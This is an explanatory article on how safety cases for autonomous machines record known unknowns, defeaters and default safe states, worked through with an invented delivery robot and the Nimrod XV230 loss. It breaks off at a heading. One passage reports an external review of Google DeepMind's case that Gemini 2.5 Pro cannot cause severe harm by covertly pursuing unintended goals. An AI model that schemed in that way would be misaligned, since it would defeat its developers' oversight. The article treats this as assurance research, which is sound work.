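# Documenting known unknowns and default safe states in safety cases for autonomous systems

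## What a safety case records and what a safe state is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of chemical plants wrote safety cases decades before developers of self-driving vehicles, drones and robots did. For a machine with no human driver, it is very important to record what the developers do not know about the machine and its surroundings, and what the machine does by default when it meets a condition it cannot handle.

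Much of the field defines a safety case in the same way. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), contractors must supply a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) quotes the same wording from UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for autonomous products. Because the definition is limited to a stated use and setting, a safety case for dry pavements in one town does not support a claim about snow in another.

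One invented example is a pavement delivery robot about the size of a picnic cooler. It carries groceries at walking pace and crosses side roads by rolling down one kerb ramp and up the next, using a camera and a depth sensor to find the kerb. Similar robots are already common enough to cause arguments, with about 100 from two companies operating in Chicago, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. The invented robot's developers know of one untested condition, standing water deep enough to hide the kerb. They have also given the robot one default response to trouble, which is to stop where it is.

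### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Wagner and Carlan break a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as test reports and analyses, and a rationale that connects the two. Developers split each claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. Many draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club published the current rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A fragment for the delivery robot, written as text, could look like this:

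| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | The robot crosses side roads on its delivery routes with acceptable risk to people. |
| Context of claim 1 | Mapped routes in one town; side roads with a 30 km/h limit; daylight; no snow or ice. |
| Strategy | Argue over each identified hazard of crossing a side road. |
| Assumption behind the strategy | The hazard analysis has found every credible hazard of crossing. |
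| Claim 1.1 | On dry or rain-wet paving, the robot locates the kerb in time in at least 299 of 300 approaches. |
| Evidence for 1.1 | Test report: 2,000 approaches, two late detections. |
| Claim 1.2 | The robot locates the kerb in time when standing water covers it. |
| Evidence for 1.2 | None. |
| Claim 1.3 | When the robot cannot locate the kerb, it stops where it is, and the risk there is acceptable. |
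| Evidence for 1.3 | Brake test report: the robot stops within 30 cm from full speed on wet paving. |

In a diagram like this, the writers assert that the lower claims, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. SCSC is explicit that using the notation does not make an argument true. The reasoning is also usually inductive, and as Wagner and Carlan explain, true premises then support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. The layout does help a critical reader find the weak places quickly. Claim 1.2 has no evidence, and the notation marks such undeveloped support with a hollow diamond under the claim. Claim 1.3 is weaker than it looks, because the brake test shows that the robot stops but not whether it stops in a good place.

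The notation also forbids loops, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. This rules out a common mistake, in which two arguments seem sound separately but rely on each other. For example, a developer might excuse a mediocre kerb detector because the robot stops whenever detection fails, and then excuse a poorly examined stop because the detector hardly ever fails.

The SCSC defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The fragment's assumption that the analysis has found every credible hazard follows an example in the standard. No test could confirm it, and a single overlooked hazard would make it false. Writing it down is still better than leaving it implicit, because a reviewer can then challenge it. Adelard, which sells software for building these arguments, notes that an explicit assumption can mark uncertainty or a matter that another party has to settle.

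Leaving matters to other parties creates a separate problem. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), written by a vehicle-industry working group, divides the safety of road transport into claims about the vehicle, its occupants, and the road network and its supporting services. All three claims can hold while the overall claim fails, because one party has relied on a false assumption about another's work and no organisation is responsible for checking. Delivery robots have already had this problem. Streetsblog's *Pedestrian Delivery Robots Have a Lot of the Same Challenges as Pedestrians* (2022) describes pilot robots in Detroit that struggled to cross a wide road because the walk signal was too short and they could not use the median. The city sets the signal and the developer sets the robot's speed, and each choice can be sensible on its own. MISRA does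 not expect anyone to take charge of the whole, and instead suggests that each organisation publish the significant assumptions it makes about the others.

### Hazard and residual risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) traces the vocabulary through the international standards. A hazard becomes a hazardous event when it occurs in a scenario that could lead to harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. For the delivery robot, being in the roadway unintentionally is a hazard. Rolling off a hidden kerb in front of a cyclist is a hazardous event, and the cyclist's broken collarbone is the harm.

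Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures have been applied. It never reaches zero for a machine in public space, and Salem and colleagues point out that nobody can prove complete mitigation in an open environment. Developers therefore estimate the residual risk and compare it with a level they have declared acceptable. The estimate has more parts than one might expect, because a protective function brings risks of its own. Salem and colleagues take over a breakdown by Fowler, a critic of safety standards in transport, which amounts to this sum:

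residual risk = R(min) + R(L) + R(C)

R(min) is the risk that would remain if every safety function worked perfectly. R(L) is the risk from functions that fail to act when they should, such as a robot that does not stop. R(C) is the risk from functions that act wrongly, such as a robot that halts for no reason. If a robot stops exactly as designed, but halfway across a road, the danger belongs to R(min) because nothing has failed. Reducing that risk requires a different choice of response, because with better brakes or more reliable electronics the robot would still stop in the road.

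### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

A risk estimate can be uncertain because of chance variation or lack of knowledge. Chance variation, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the scatter that remains however well one understands the process. For example, the robot's stopping distance on wet paving varies slightly from run to run, and further tests would measure the spread without making the next stop predictable. Lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, is a gap that information could close. The developers don't know how often the detector misses a flooded kerb, but a week of testing with a hose and sandbags would tell them a good deal. Wagner and Carlan build their framework around feedback loops meant to resolve both kinds of uncertainty in claims about residual risk.

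The difference is easy to miss once everything is expressed as a number. Two late detections in 2,000 approaches support a rate below 1 in 300 with about 95 per cent confidence, provided the test approaches resemble real deliveries. That calculation accounts for chance but not for standing water, which was absent from all 2,000 approaches. If an engineer wrote "1 in 300" beside claim 1.2 as a guess, it would look the same on the page as the calculated figure. The UK Ministry of Defence guards against this by having contractors record the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind each risk estimate, so that someone else can reconstruct it. It accepts justified qualitative estimates where numbers are impractical.

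A known unknown is a gap in knowledge that the developers have identified, and the flooded kerb is one. An unknown unknown is a hazardous condition or weakness that nobody on the project has yet thought of. By its nature it has no line in the fragment, although its existence would falsify the assumption that the hazard list is complete. (A stated gap that prevents full confidence in a claim is an assurance deficit, and a recorded reason why part of the argument might be wrong is a defeater.)

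Once the developers have recorded a known unknown, they have to decide whether to operate anyway. The UK Ministry of Defence requires the safety case report to give a rationale for operating despite missing evidence, and ways to mitigate the residual risk. Its guidance for project teams, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls the resulting restrictions "caveats" and lists questions to settle before relying on them. If the robot's caveat is "do not cross where water covers the kerb", the developers would need to ask whether the dispatcher who assigns deliveries knows about it, who or what enforces it during a cloudburst, and whether the detour around a flooded corner could lead across a busier road. If another caveat bars the robot from operating after dark, a long detour on a winter afternoon could breach that one too. The guidance also warns against rushing such decisions to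 meet a project milestone.

### From the edge of the design domain to a safe state

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, and adds that the conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. The context of claim 1 in the fragment is a rough ODD.

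A fallback is the response that takes a machine out of normal operation when it cannot continue. It is meant to bring the machine to a safe state, one in which the risk is acceptable. For automated road vehicles, the stopped end state is usually called the minimal risk condition.

Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then achieves a safe state. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the defined conditions, the guidance suggests restricting them further.

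Restricting the ODD makes the robot safer only if something, such as a sensor, a weather feed or a human dispatcher, can detect when the robot has reached the boundary. For the flooded kerb, the developers could add "no standing water over the kerb" to the ODD and delete claim 1.2. The gap would then move to the detection step, because the robot would have to recognise that water is covering a kerb it cannot see. To a camera, a shallow puddle on flat paving can look much like a deep one over a 12 cm drop.

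The record of unknowns and the record of default responses belong together because the fallback has to work even when the developers do not understand what went wrong. It is the usual response to a condition the machine cannot handle. Developers cannot tailor it to a cause they do not understand, but they can tie it to a symptom. The UK Ministry of Defence asks contractors to identify observable attributes of a product that could serve as triggers for mitigation. A good trigger for the robot is the sensors failing to find a kerb that the map places two metres ahead. A stop triggered by that mismatch works whether the cause is standing water, fallen leaves, a dropped tarpaulin or something nobody has imagined. It offers no protection when the detector reports a kerb in the wrong place with high confidence, because no symptom appears to trigger the fallback.

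The response also has to be acceptable wherever the trigger might occur, and "stop where it is" is not. On a wide pavement, a stationary robot is a nuisance that people walk around. On a side road 7 m wide, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs just under five seconds to cross, and a car at 30 km/h covers about 39 m in that time. A driver that far away when the robot sets off will find the road clear if the robot keeps moving, but will have to notice a knee-high object and brake for it if the robot stops in the middle.

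A robot can be motionless without being in a safe state. On 15 January 2026 a passenger train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot that had been stopped on the tracks for about 15 minutes, according to a witness quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Brightline train crushes delivery robot stuck on tracks in Miami* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) reports that no one was reported hurt and that the operator, Coco Robotics, blamed a "rare hardware failure". The robot had stopped because it broke down, not because it was carrying out a planned fallback, but it was in the train's path either way. FOX 29's *Food delivery robot struck by truck while crossing street in Philadelphia* describes a robot that entered a crossing against the signal, was hit by a truck, stopped briefly and then drove on with a damaged wheel. It is hard to say whether stopping or driving on was the better response,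 and a developer would want to settle that question beforehand.

Even stopping on the pavement can be unsafe. In October 2019 the University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship Technologies' delivery robots after Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, described being "trapped" on Forbes Avenue by a robot. *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (The Pitt News, 2019) reports her explanation that robots waiting to cross stood in the kerb ramp and wheelchair users could not get past them. That robot was operating normally, but a fallback stop in the same spot would also block the ramp, probably for longer. A hazard list that covers only collisions with the robot would omit this hazard.

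Claim 1.3 therefore has to be split by location. On the pavement, clear of any ramp, the robot stops. In the roadway, it should keep going until it is off the road. This raises the known unknown again, because the kerb separates the place where stopping is reasonable from the place where it is dangerous. If water hides the far kerb, the robot is left in the road with nowhere it can identify as safe. One repair is to make the robot locate both kerbs before it sets off, so that most of the doubtful cases end in a stop on the near pavement. The robot would then refuse some crossings when the road was passable, and the developers would still need evidence that the sensors can detect a kerb from 7 m away, in the rain, with parked cars in between.

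## How safety cases came to record their own doubts

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a bay in the lower fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

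BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's makers, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

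According to the review's executive summary, which a training company republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards on the hazard list "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards carried both labels, including H73, the risk of fire from the duct that later ignited the fuel, destroying the aircraft.

Several people then had a chance to act on that entry. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of them. Later the project team went through the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave blames a widespread belief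 that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the safety case existed.

The Nimrod safety case therefore recorded doubts, but the open entries did not stop anyone from approving it. The project team could also relabel H73 as tolerable without sound evidence. A diagram can make this kind of failure harder to spot. In the same speech, Haddon-Cave repeats a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York about diagrams that contain the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log for details. Someone who looks only at the diagram will see a finished claim, even if 40 per cent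 of the log is open.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that their writers would not start by assuming a system was safe. He also wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for operators and maintainers. DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, counts the creation of an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, among the review's most significant results. These reforms dealt mainly with who writes and checks a safety case. Researchers meanwhile worked on how writers should state a doubt and what would justify setting it aside.

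### Assurance deficits and confidence arguments

Two years after the review, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed a way to make assurance deficits part of the argument. Every safety case has some of these gaps in knowledge, so developers have to find them and decide which ones they can accept.

The main criticism in the paper is that developers mix claims about the system, such as how its design controls a hazard, with reasons for trusting the evidence, such as how carefully the testers worked. The combined argument grows long, and its weak points become easy to miss. Hawkins and colleagues therefore limit the safety argument to claims about the system and its hazards, and use a separate confidence argument to explain why a reader should believe those claims.

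The two arguments connect at the links in the safety case diagram. Each link stands for an assertion about the step from lower claims to a higher one, the stated context or a piece of evidence. The developers mark each link with a small black square and write a short confidence argument for it. This argument has to persuade a sceptical reader that the assertion is well grounded, that the developers have identified the remaining deficits, and that those deficits are too small to matter.

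In the delivery robot's safety case, one such link connects the report on 2,000 test approaches to claim 1.1, that the robot locates a dry or rain-wet kerb in time. The developers would have to argue that the report is trustworthy, for example that the crew tested the software version that the robots use on deliveries. They would also have to argue that the report is appropriate evidence for this claim, which depends on whether the test kerbs resemble those on the delivery routes.

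Developers can accept a remaining deficit if they can argue either that filling the gap would be unlikely to reveal significant evidence against their claim, or that the rest of the safety case hardly depends on that claim. In the paper's worked example, an insulin pump, one deficit is that a commercial word processor might have corrupted the design document. The paper accepts this deficit on both grounds, because nobody has reported such faults in the word processor and tests of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document.

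The flooded kerb fails on both. Water reflects light, so an engineer would expect a test with a hose to turn up some missed kerbs. The rest of the argument also depends heavily on the answer, because the robot can only stop for a missing kerb if it notices that the kerb is missing. For a deficit like this, Hawkins and colleagues offer four remedies:

- change the design, for example by adding a sensor that works through water
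- change how the robot operates, for example by keeping it away from flooded crossings
- add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, such as a surveyed map of kerb positions
- collect the missing evidence, here with a hose and sandbags.

Developers could go on collecting evidence forever, so one proposal is to match the effort to the risk that the deficit carries. Experts have to judge that risk, which is a weak point because an expert who already shares the belief that a machine is safe will find most of its deficits harmless.

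Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit. If the delivery robot's developers built a simulator from recordings of their 2,000 approaches, its results would match the test report and appear to confirm it, even though neither would include any standing water.

### Counting the doubts removed

A confidence argument of this kind gives readers reasons to trust a claim but does not measure how much they should trust it. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein observed that engineers had no agreed way to measure this. Their longer report, *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), takes up the philosopher Francis Bacon's principle that confidence in a hypothesis grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines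 confidence as "absence of doubt". This approach of eliminating doubts became known as eliminative argumentation.

Goodenough and colleagues write the step from evidence to claim like this:

if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence and C is the claim. R, S and T are defeaters, meaning reasons why the step might fail. The dots are an important part of the formula, because nobody ever knows the complete list. The authors compare this with hazard analysis, which is also unlikely to find every hazard. They distinguish three kinds of defeater, and each kind leads the developers to look in a different place:

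| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for claim 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | Delivery logs show late detections on dry paving more often than once in 300 approaches. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The test crew recorded some late detections as being in time. |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Every test kerb had a sharp new edge, but many kerbs on the delivery routes are worn. |

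The undercutting defeater is the easiest to overlook because the test report can be accurate, and the delivery logs may not contradict the claim, yet the report still doesn't support it. More tests on the same new kerbs would not help, but an afternoon of testing on a street with worn kerbs might.

The paper's measure of confidence, called Baconian probability, is the number of defeaters that the developers have eliminated out of the number they have identified. The name is unfortunate, because the count does not behave like a probability. Suppose the developers raise five doubts about claim 1.1 and eliminate four. If they then raise and eliminate five trivial doubts, the count improves from four of five to nine of ten, although nobody has learned anything useful about kerbs. If instead a good reviewer raises ten serious new doubts, the count falls to four of 15, even though the robot is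 as safe as before and the developers now understand it better.

Unlike an 80 per cent probability, "four of five" does not imply a 20 per cent chance that the claim is false, because the one remaining doubt could be negligible or fatal. Even five of five would not mean certainty, since the dots in the formula stand for doubts that nobody has raised. The count shows how far the developers have worked through a particular list of doubts, and it should appear with that list. Patrick Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 paper on confidence arguments, later wrote the NASA memorandum *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016).

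Ordinary probabilities are also difficult to use here. Goodenough and colleagues recount a result by Littlewood and Wright, who modelled a claim that rests on two separate arguments. In the model, adding the second argument could even reduce confidence in the claim, for example by casting doubt on something the first relies on.

### Leveson's objection and Assurance 2.0

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems, raised a more basic objection in 2011. She argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because engineers who have to argue that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She preferred hazard analysis, in which engineers try to find how the machine could cause harm. Haddon-Cave similarly lists, among the faults of military safety cases, a tendency to argue that an aircraft is safe without examining how its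 hazards might make it unsafe.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), who defend safety cases, concede in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that the people who judge an argument are prone to confirmation bias. They propose sceptical debate, with the doubts recorded in the safety case as defeaters. Once someone attaches a defeater to a claim, the developers have to answer it, which requires them to look for evidence against their own position.

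This reply works only if the defeater is specific. An engineer can design a test from "The depth sensor may measure the reflection of a wall in the water instead of the kerb", but not from "The detector may fail". It also matters who raises the doubts, because developers who choose their own can choose easy ones. Even a specific, correct doubt can go unanswered for years, as an entry in the Nimrod's hazard list did. After more than a decade of new notations, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) similarly argues that better processes will improve safety cases more than new notations or tools. It proposes a process in which developers look for ways the system may not be safe. Leveson's objection therefore still applies when developers have raised all the doubts themselves, but it has less force when outsiders have raised them and approval depends on the answers.

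Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed since 2020, makes the search for defeaters a standard part of the assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single number can express confidence in a safety case, and they assess it from three perspectives. For the positive perspective, assessors judge whether the evidence and reasoning justify the claim, treating the argument as a logical proof that is either sound or not. They look for defeaters for the negative perspective, and then consider the doubts that remain for the third.

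They accept a case only if it meets a strict standard they call indefeasibility. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, explain that this means no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A doubt can stay in the safety case if it is not credible or would not change the conclusion. For the delivery robot, a measuring tape that reads 1 cm too long is a credible doubt about the brake test, but the robot would still stop well within the space it needs. A worry that loud music might confuse the camera would matter if it were true, but nobody has a reason to think it is. The doubt about the flooded kerb is credible and could overturn claim 1, so the developers would have to resolve it or make a narrower claim.

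This is close to the 2011 test for assurance deficits, in which developers also judge how likely unfavourable evidence is and how much depends on it. Hawkins and colleagues let developers weigh the cost of closing a gap against the risk it poses. Assurance 2.0 is stricter, because an argument with one credible, decisive doubt is not indefeasible, however expensive the doubt would be to remove.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a safety case for an AI model. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. They praised the company for naming some possible defeaters itself, but listed "unresolved defeaters" among the argument's faults. Two of the reviewers then searched every element of the argument for more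 defeaters, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work.

The company had claimed that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm. The reviewers searched for counter-examples and found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers although nobody had hidden anything. This supports the view that deliberately searching for defeaters turns up counter-evidence, but it is only one review, with no comparison group of equally careful readers who worked without the method.

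### Defeater Cards

Even developers who take defeaters seriously have had no standard way to record them. In June 2026, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues at Iowa State University proposed a one-page form in *Defeater Cards*. They reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and related kinds of documentation, and drew from them 16 criteria for a good record. Several criteria cover where a doubt came from, such as how someone found it, what prompted the discovery and which version of the system it applies to. Others cover the expertise of the people involved, the reasons for taking the doubt seriously or dismissing it, the limits of any mitigation, and the history of the debate.

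The form arranges this under six questions:

- What: the claim in doubt, a description of the problem and its source.
- Why: the reasoning, its assumptions and the severity.
- Who: the expertise of the people, or the tools, that examined it.
- When: the triggering event, how often it occurs and the stage of the project.
- Where: the component and the operating conditions.
- How: the mitigation, how reliable it is, its limits and the residual risk.

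A header gives the date, version and status, such as open, mitigated or residual. Gohar and colleagues found that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and the questions are meant to draw out more useful defeaters.

The first case study concerns a small drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The claim is that the drone reliably detects other aircraft and hazards in the air. The doubt is that when its sensors disagree, the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The "Why" section of the card reveals a hidden assumption that several sensors back each other up. If the sensors are badly calibrated, combining their data can amplify their errors.

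The mitigation on this card is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That could help with glare, but the doubt described on the card also includes radar clutter, which the camera's angle doesn't affect. The residual-risk entry does list the failure of several sensors at once as a remaining risk. A reader can notice the mismatch quickly because the problem and the remedy are on the same page, which is a good argument for the form. The card also reports delayed manoeuvres in two of eight test flights, and elsewhere a frequency of 15 per cent in 100 missions, without explaining how the two samples are related, so somebody still has to check the numbers people enter on the form.

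The second case study is a circuit made of DNA, with possible uses in drug delivery. The team has also published twelve more cards for seven systems. It reports from its own experience that reviewers could understand the cards, but it has not run a user study, and nobody has yet shown that reviewers who use the cards find more weaknesses or make better decisions. The team also warns of "defeater hacking", in which developers pick or leave out doubts so that the argument looks robust. Developers who reported only how many doubts they had removed would have a strong reason to do this.

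### A record for the flooded kerb

A complete record for the delivery robot's standing-water doubt could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | Standing water can hide the kerb from the camera and depth sensor, so the robot may miss the kerb or place it wrongly. |
| Status | Open. |
| Source | Review of the test log, October 2026: none of the 2,000 approaches involved standing water. |
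| Scope | Side-road crossings on the mapped routes, wherever water hides the edge of the kerb. Rain-wet paving without standing water falls under claim 1.1. |
| Affected claims | 1.2 directly; 1.3, because the robot stops only if it notices that the kerb is missing; claim 1 through both. |
| Severity | High: the robot could roll into traffic or stop in the roadway. Likelihood unknown. |
| Mitigation | Dispatchers send no robot across a side road during heavy rain or for 12 hours afterwards. At every crossing, the robot must locate both kerbs before it sets off. Otherwise it waits on the pavement, clear of the ramp. |
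| Limits of the mitigation | A blocked drain or burst pipe can flood a corner in dry weather. The check on both kerbs fails if the detector confidently reports a kerb in the wrong place. |
| Residual risk | A robot enters the road at a corner that has flooded in dry weather, after a confident wrong detection. Nobody has estimated how often this would happen. The operations director accepts the risk until 31 January 2027. |
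| Owner | The lead perception engineer, who must complete the hose test by that date. If the test is late, the robots stop crossing side roads. |
| Events that reopen the record after closure | A new camera, depth sensor or detector version; a new town; any report of a robot driving into standing water. |

The severity entry gives no probability because the developers have no data for one, but the hose test could supply some. If the team varies the depth, the light and the type of kerb, about 900 flooded approaches without a late detection would support a late-detection rate below 1 in 300 with 95 per cent confidence, the standard that claim 1.1 already meets. If the robot misses kerbs in the test, the engineer cannot close the record by reporting that the test is complete, because the doubt will have become a known failure. The developers will then have to drop claim 1.2 and show that the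 robots can reliably stay away from flooded corners.

The robot's record adds an owner to the Iowa State form, which has a place for the people who examined a doubt but none for the person who has to resolve it. The Nimrod case shows why an owner is needed. Many open hazards carried a recommendation for further work, and three organisations each behaved as if another had dealt with it. The British military's current manual on safety cases for aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, tells units to make sure people know when they are "evidence owners" and to empower them to report weaknesses they find in routine work. The owner on the robot's record also has a deadline with a consequence, so the entry cannot stay open indefinitely while deliveries continue.

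The last row addresses the opposite problem, a closed entry that nobody looks at again. A supplier could replace the depth sensor with a cheaper model two years later, after the engineer who ran the hose test has left. Data from the robots themselves can also trigger some reopenings. For example, a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, could count how often the detector's kerb readings don't match the map.

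A strict reviewer would challenge the residual risk entry. Under the Assurance 2.0 test, the doubt is credible and could overturn claim 1, so a director's signature does not make it acceptable. The director might respond by sending an attendant with each robot until the engineer has finished the hose test. Or the developers could temporarily withdraw claim 1 and keep the robots to routes without side roads. The record does not settle this dispute, but it lists the person with whom the reviewer can raise it and the date by which it must be resolved.

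### When a list of doubts becomes too long to judge

The record above covers one doubt about one claim. A full safety case might have 500 claims, and three doubts about each would make 1,500 records. Reading them at 20 minutes each would take a reviewer 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Few people who approve a product have that much time, and many would trust that someone else had read the details, as the Nimrod's project team did.

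Haddon-Cave had seen the result in safety case diagrams that were yards long and documents that gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. He commented that there is "a false comfort in complexity". Hawkins and colleagues admit that in a large safety case, developers may not be able to write a confidence argument for every link. They suggest starting with the links that matter most for reducing risk, which would probably leave out the doubt about the insulin pump's word processor.

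None of these papers gives a maximum number of doubts, and a maximum would not be much use, since 200 well-sorted doubts are easier to judge than 40 in no order. A better test is whether the person who approves the system can name the open doubts that could reverse the decision and explain why it is reasonable to go ahead despite each one. If they cannot, the list is too long or badly sorted. For a delivery robot, there might be about a dozen such doubts. The rest can go in an appendix.

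Sorting doubts is risky because a serious one can end up in the appendix. The Nimrod's project team, for example, classed hazard H73 as tolerable. Someone who had no part in the sorting should therefore check a sample of the low-ranked entries, and the developers should record which doubts they dismissed and why. Gohar and colleagues point out that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones.

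*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the decision-maker as well as the documents. The concern is that AI tools now produce safety documents that look coherent although no human understands them. Under the proposal, the person who approves a system would write a short statement of what they understand, what they do not, and whether the gaps matter. Others would then ask questions to check whether that person can explain the argument and predict what would invalidate it. The paper applies this to an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI agent to write code for its robots. It shows that such questions can be written for a realistic case, but they have not yet been put to anyone who has to make a decision. At the Nimrod handover, a request to explain hazard H73 would probably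 have revealed that QinetiQ's representative had not read the reports.

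## From switching off to the minimal risk condition

Engineers have long designed machines so that losing power makes them safe. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, for example, so a burst hose applies them. In a gas boiler, a spring closes the fuel valve when the current stops. The designer does not have to predict why the power will fail, because every cause leads to the same harmless state. Many factories and chemical plants still rely on this approach.

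The delivery robot could follow the same rule with a spring-loaded brake that engages whenever the motors lose power. The brake would keep an unpowered robot from rolling down a sloping pavement, but it would also hold the robot in front of traffic if the power failed in the middle of a side road. Switching off is a good default only where the unpowered state is harmless and the machine can reach it in time.

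### A safe state and a deadline

Functional-safety standards deal with the danger from faults in electronics and software. IEC 61508 covers industrial equipment in general, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. For each hazard, developers specify a safe state and how quickly the machine must respond to a fault. ISO 26262 sets this deadline through the fault tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervened. The response has to fit inside it:

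detection time + reaction time < fault tolerant time interval

Suppose the delivery robot's motor controller sticks at full speed, 1.5 m/s, when the robot is 1.2 m from the kerb. The robot will reach the edge in 0.8 s. If a monitor needs 0.2 s to detect the fault and the brakes need 0.4 s to stop the wheels, the robot will stop in time. If the robot is only 0.3 m from the kerb, it will reach the edge just as the monitor detects the fault. The developers could solve this by making the robot approach kerbs at 0.5 m/s, which would give it 0.6 s over the same distance.

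This calculation starts from a fault, but a flooded kerb can cause the same accident without one. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such hazards, and a fallback has to cover them too.

### Failing safe, degraded or operational

An aircraft in flight has no harmless unpowered state. A twin-engine airliner must be able to continue a take-off on one engine if the other fails too late for it to stop on the runway. A small drone that loses all power at a height of 120 m hits the ground in about 5 s, ignoring air resistance. When a drone loses its radio link, it may hover, land or return to its launch point. Hovering is only temporary because it drains the battery, so the drone must still be able to fly well enough to land safely. Cutting the motors can still be the best choice if a drone over an empty field is about to stray towards an airport. A walking robot similarly falls over when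 its motors lose power.

Engineers describe these differences with terms such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational", but often without defining them. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, give each term a definition that applies to a particular combination of faults, f. They assign each combination a value o(f):

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performs its function
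- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped performing its function
- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

When o(f) is 1, they also compare the system's remaining performance with its normal performance. For the delivery robot, the four possible results could look like this:

| Class | o(f) | Performance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | Normal | One of two radio modems fails, and the other carries the full connection. |
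| Fail-degraded | 1 | Reduced | A drive motor overheats on the pavement, and the robot continues at half speed. |
| Fail-safe | 0 | None | The depth sensor fails on the pavement, and the robot stops clear of any ramp. |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | Any | The battery connection breaks in mid-crossing, and the robot stops in the road. |

The class can change with the robot's position. Half speed is just slow on the pavement, but at a crossing it would double the robot's time in the road. The class can also differ between a part and the whole machine. In an example from Stolte and colleagues, two motors steer a car, and one of them goes limp after a fault. That motor is fail-safe, but the steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the force the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough to drive safely with reduced performance.

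Many engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely, for any machine that keeps a needed function going after a fault because stopping at once would be unsafe. A drone that flies home on reduced thrust fits this meaning, although Stolte and colleagues would call it fail-degraded.

Calling a whole machine "fail-safe" is risky because a single combination of faults that the developers have not covered makes the label false. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Gleirscher (2017), in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, combined ten causes of danger, such as a sensor fault or a near-collision, and obtained 7,128 possible states for one general driving situation. A safety case should therefore specify which faults a fallback covers and where. Stolte and colleagues assume that the developers have specified the machine fully and considered all its technical limits, so their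 classes do not cover the flooded kerb.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

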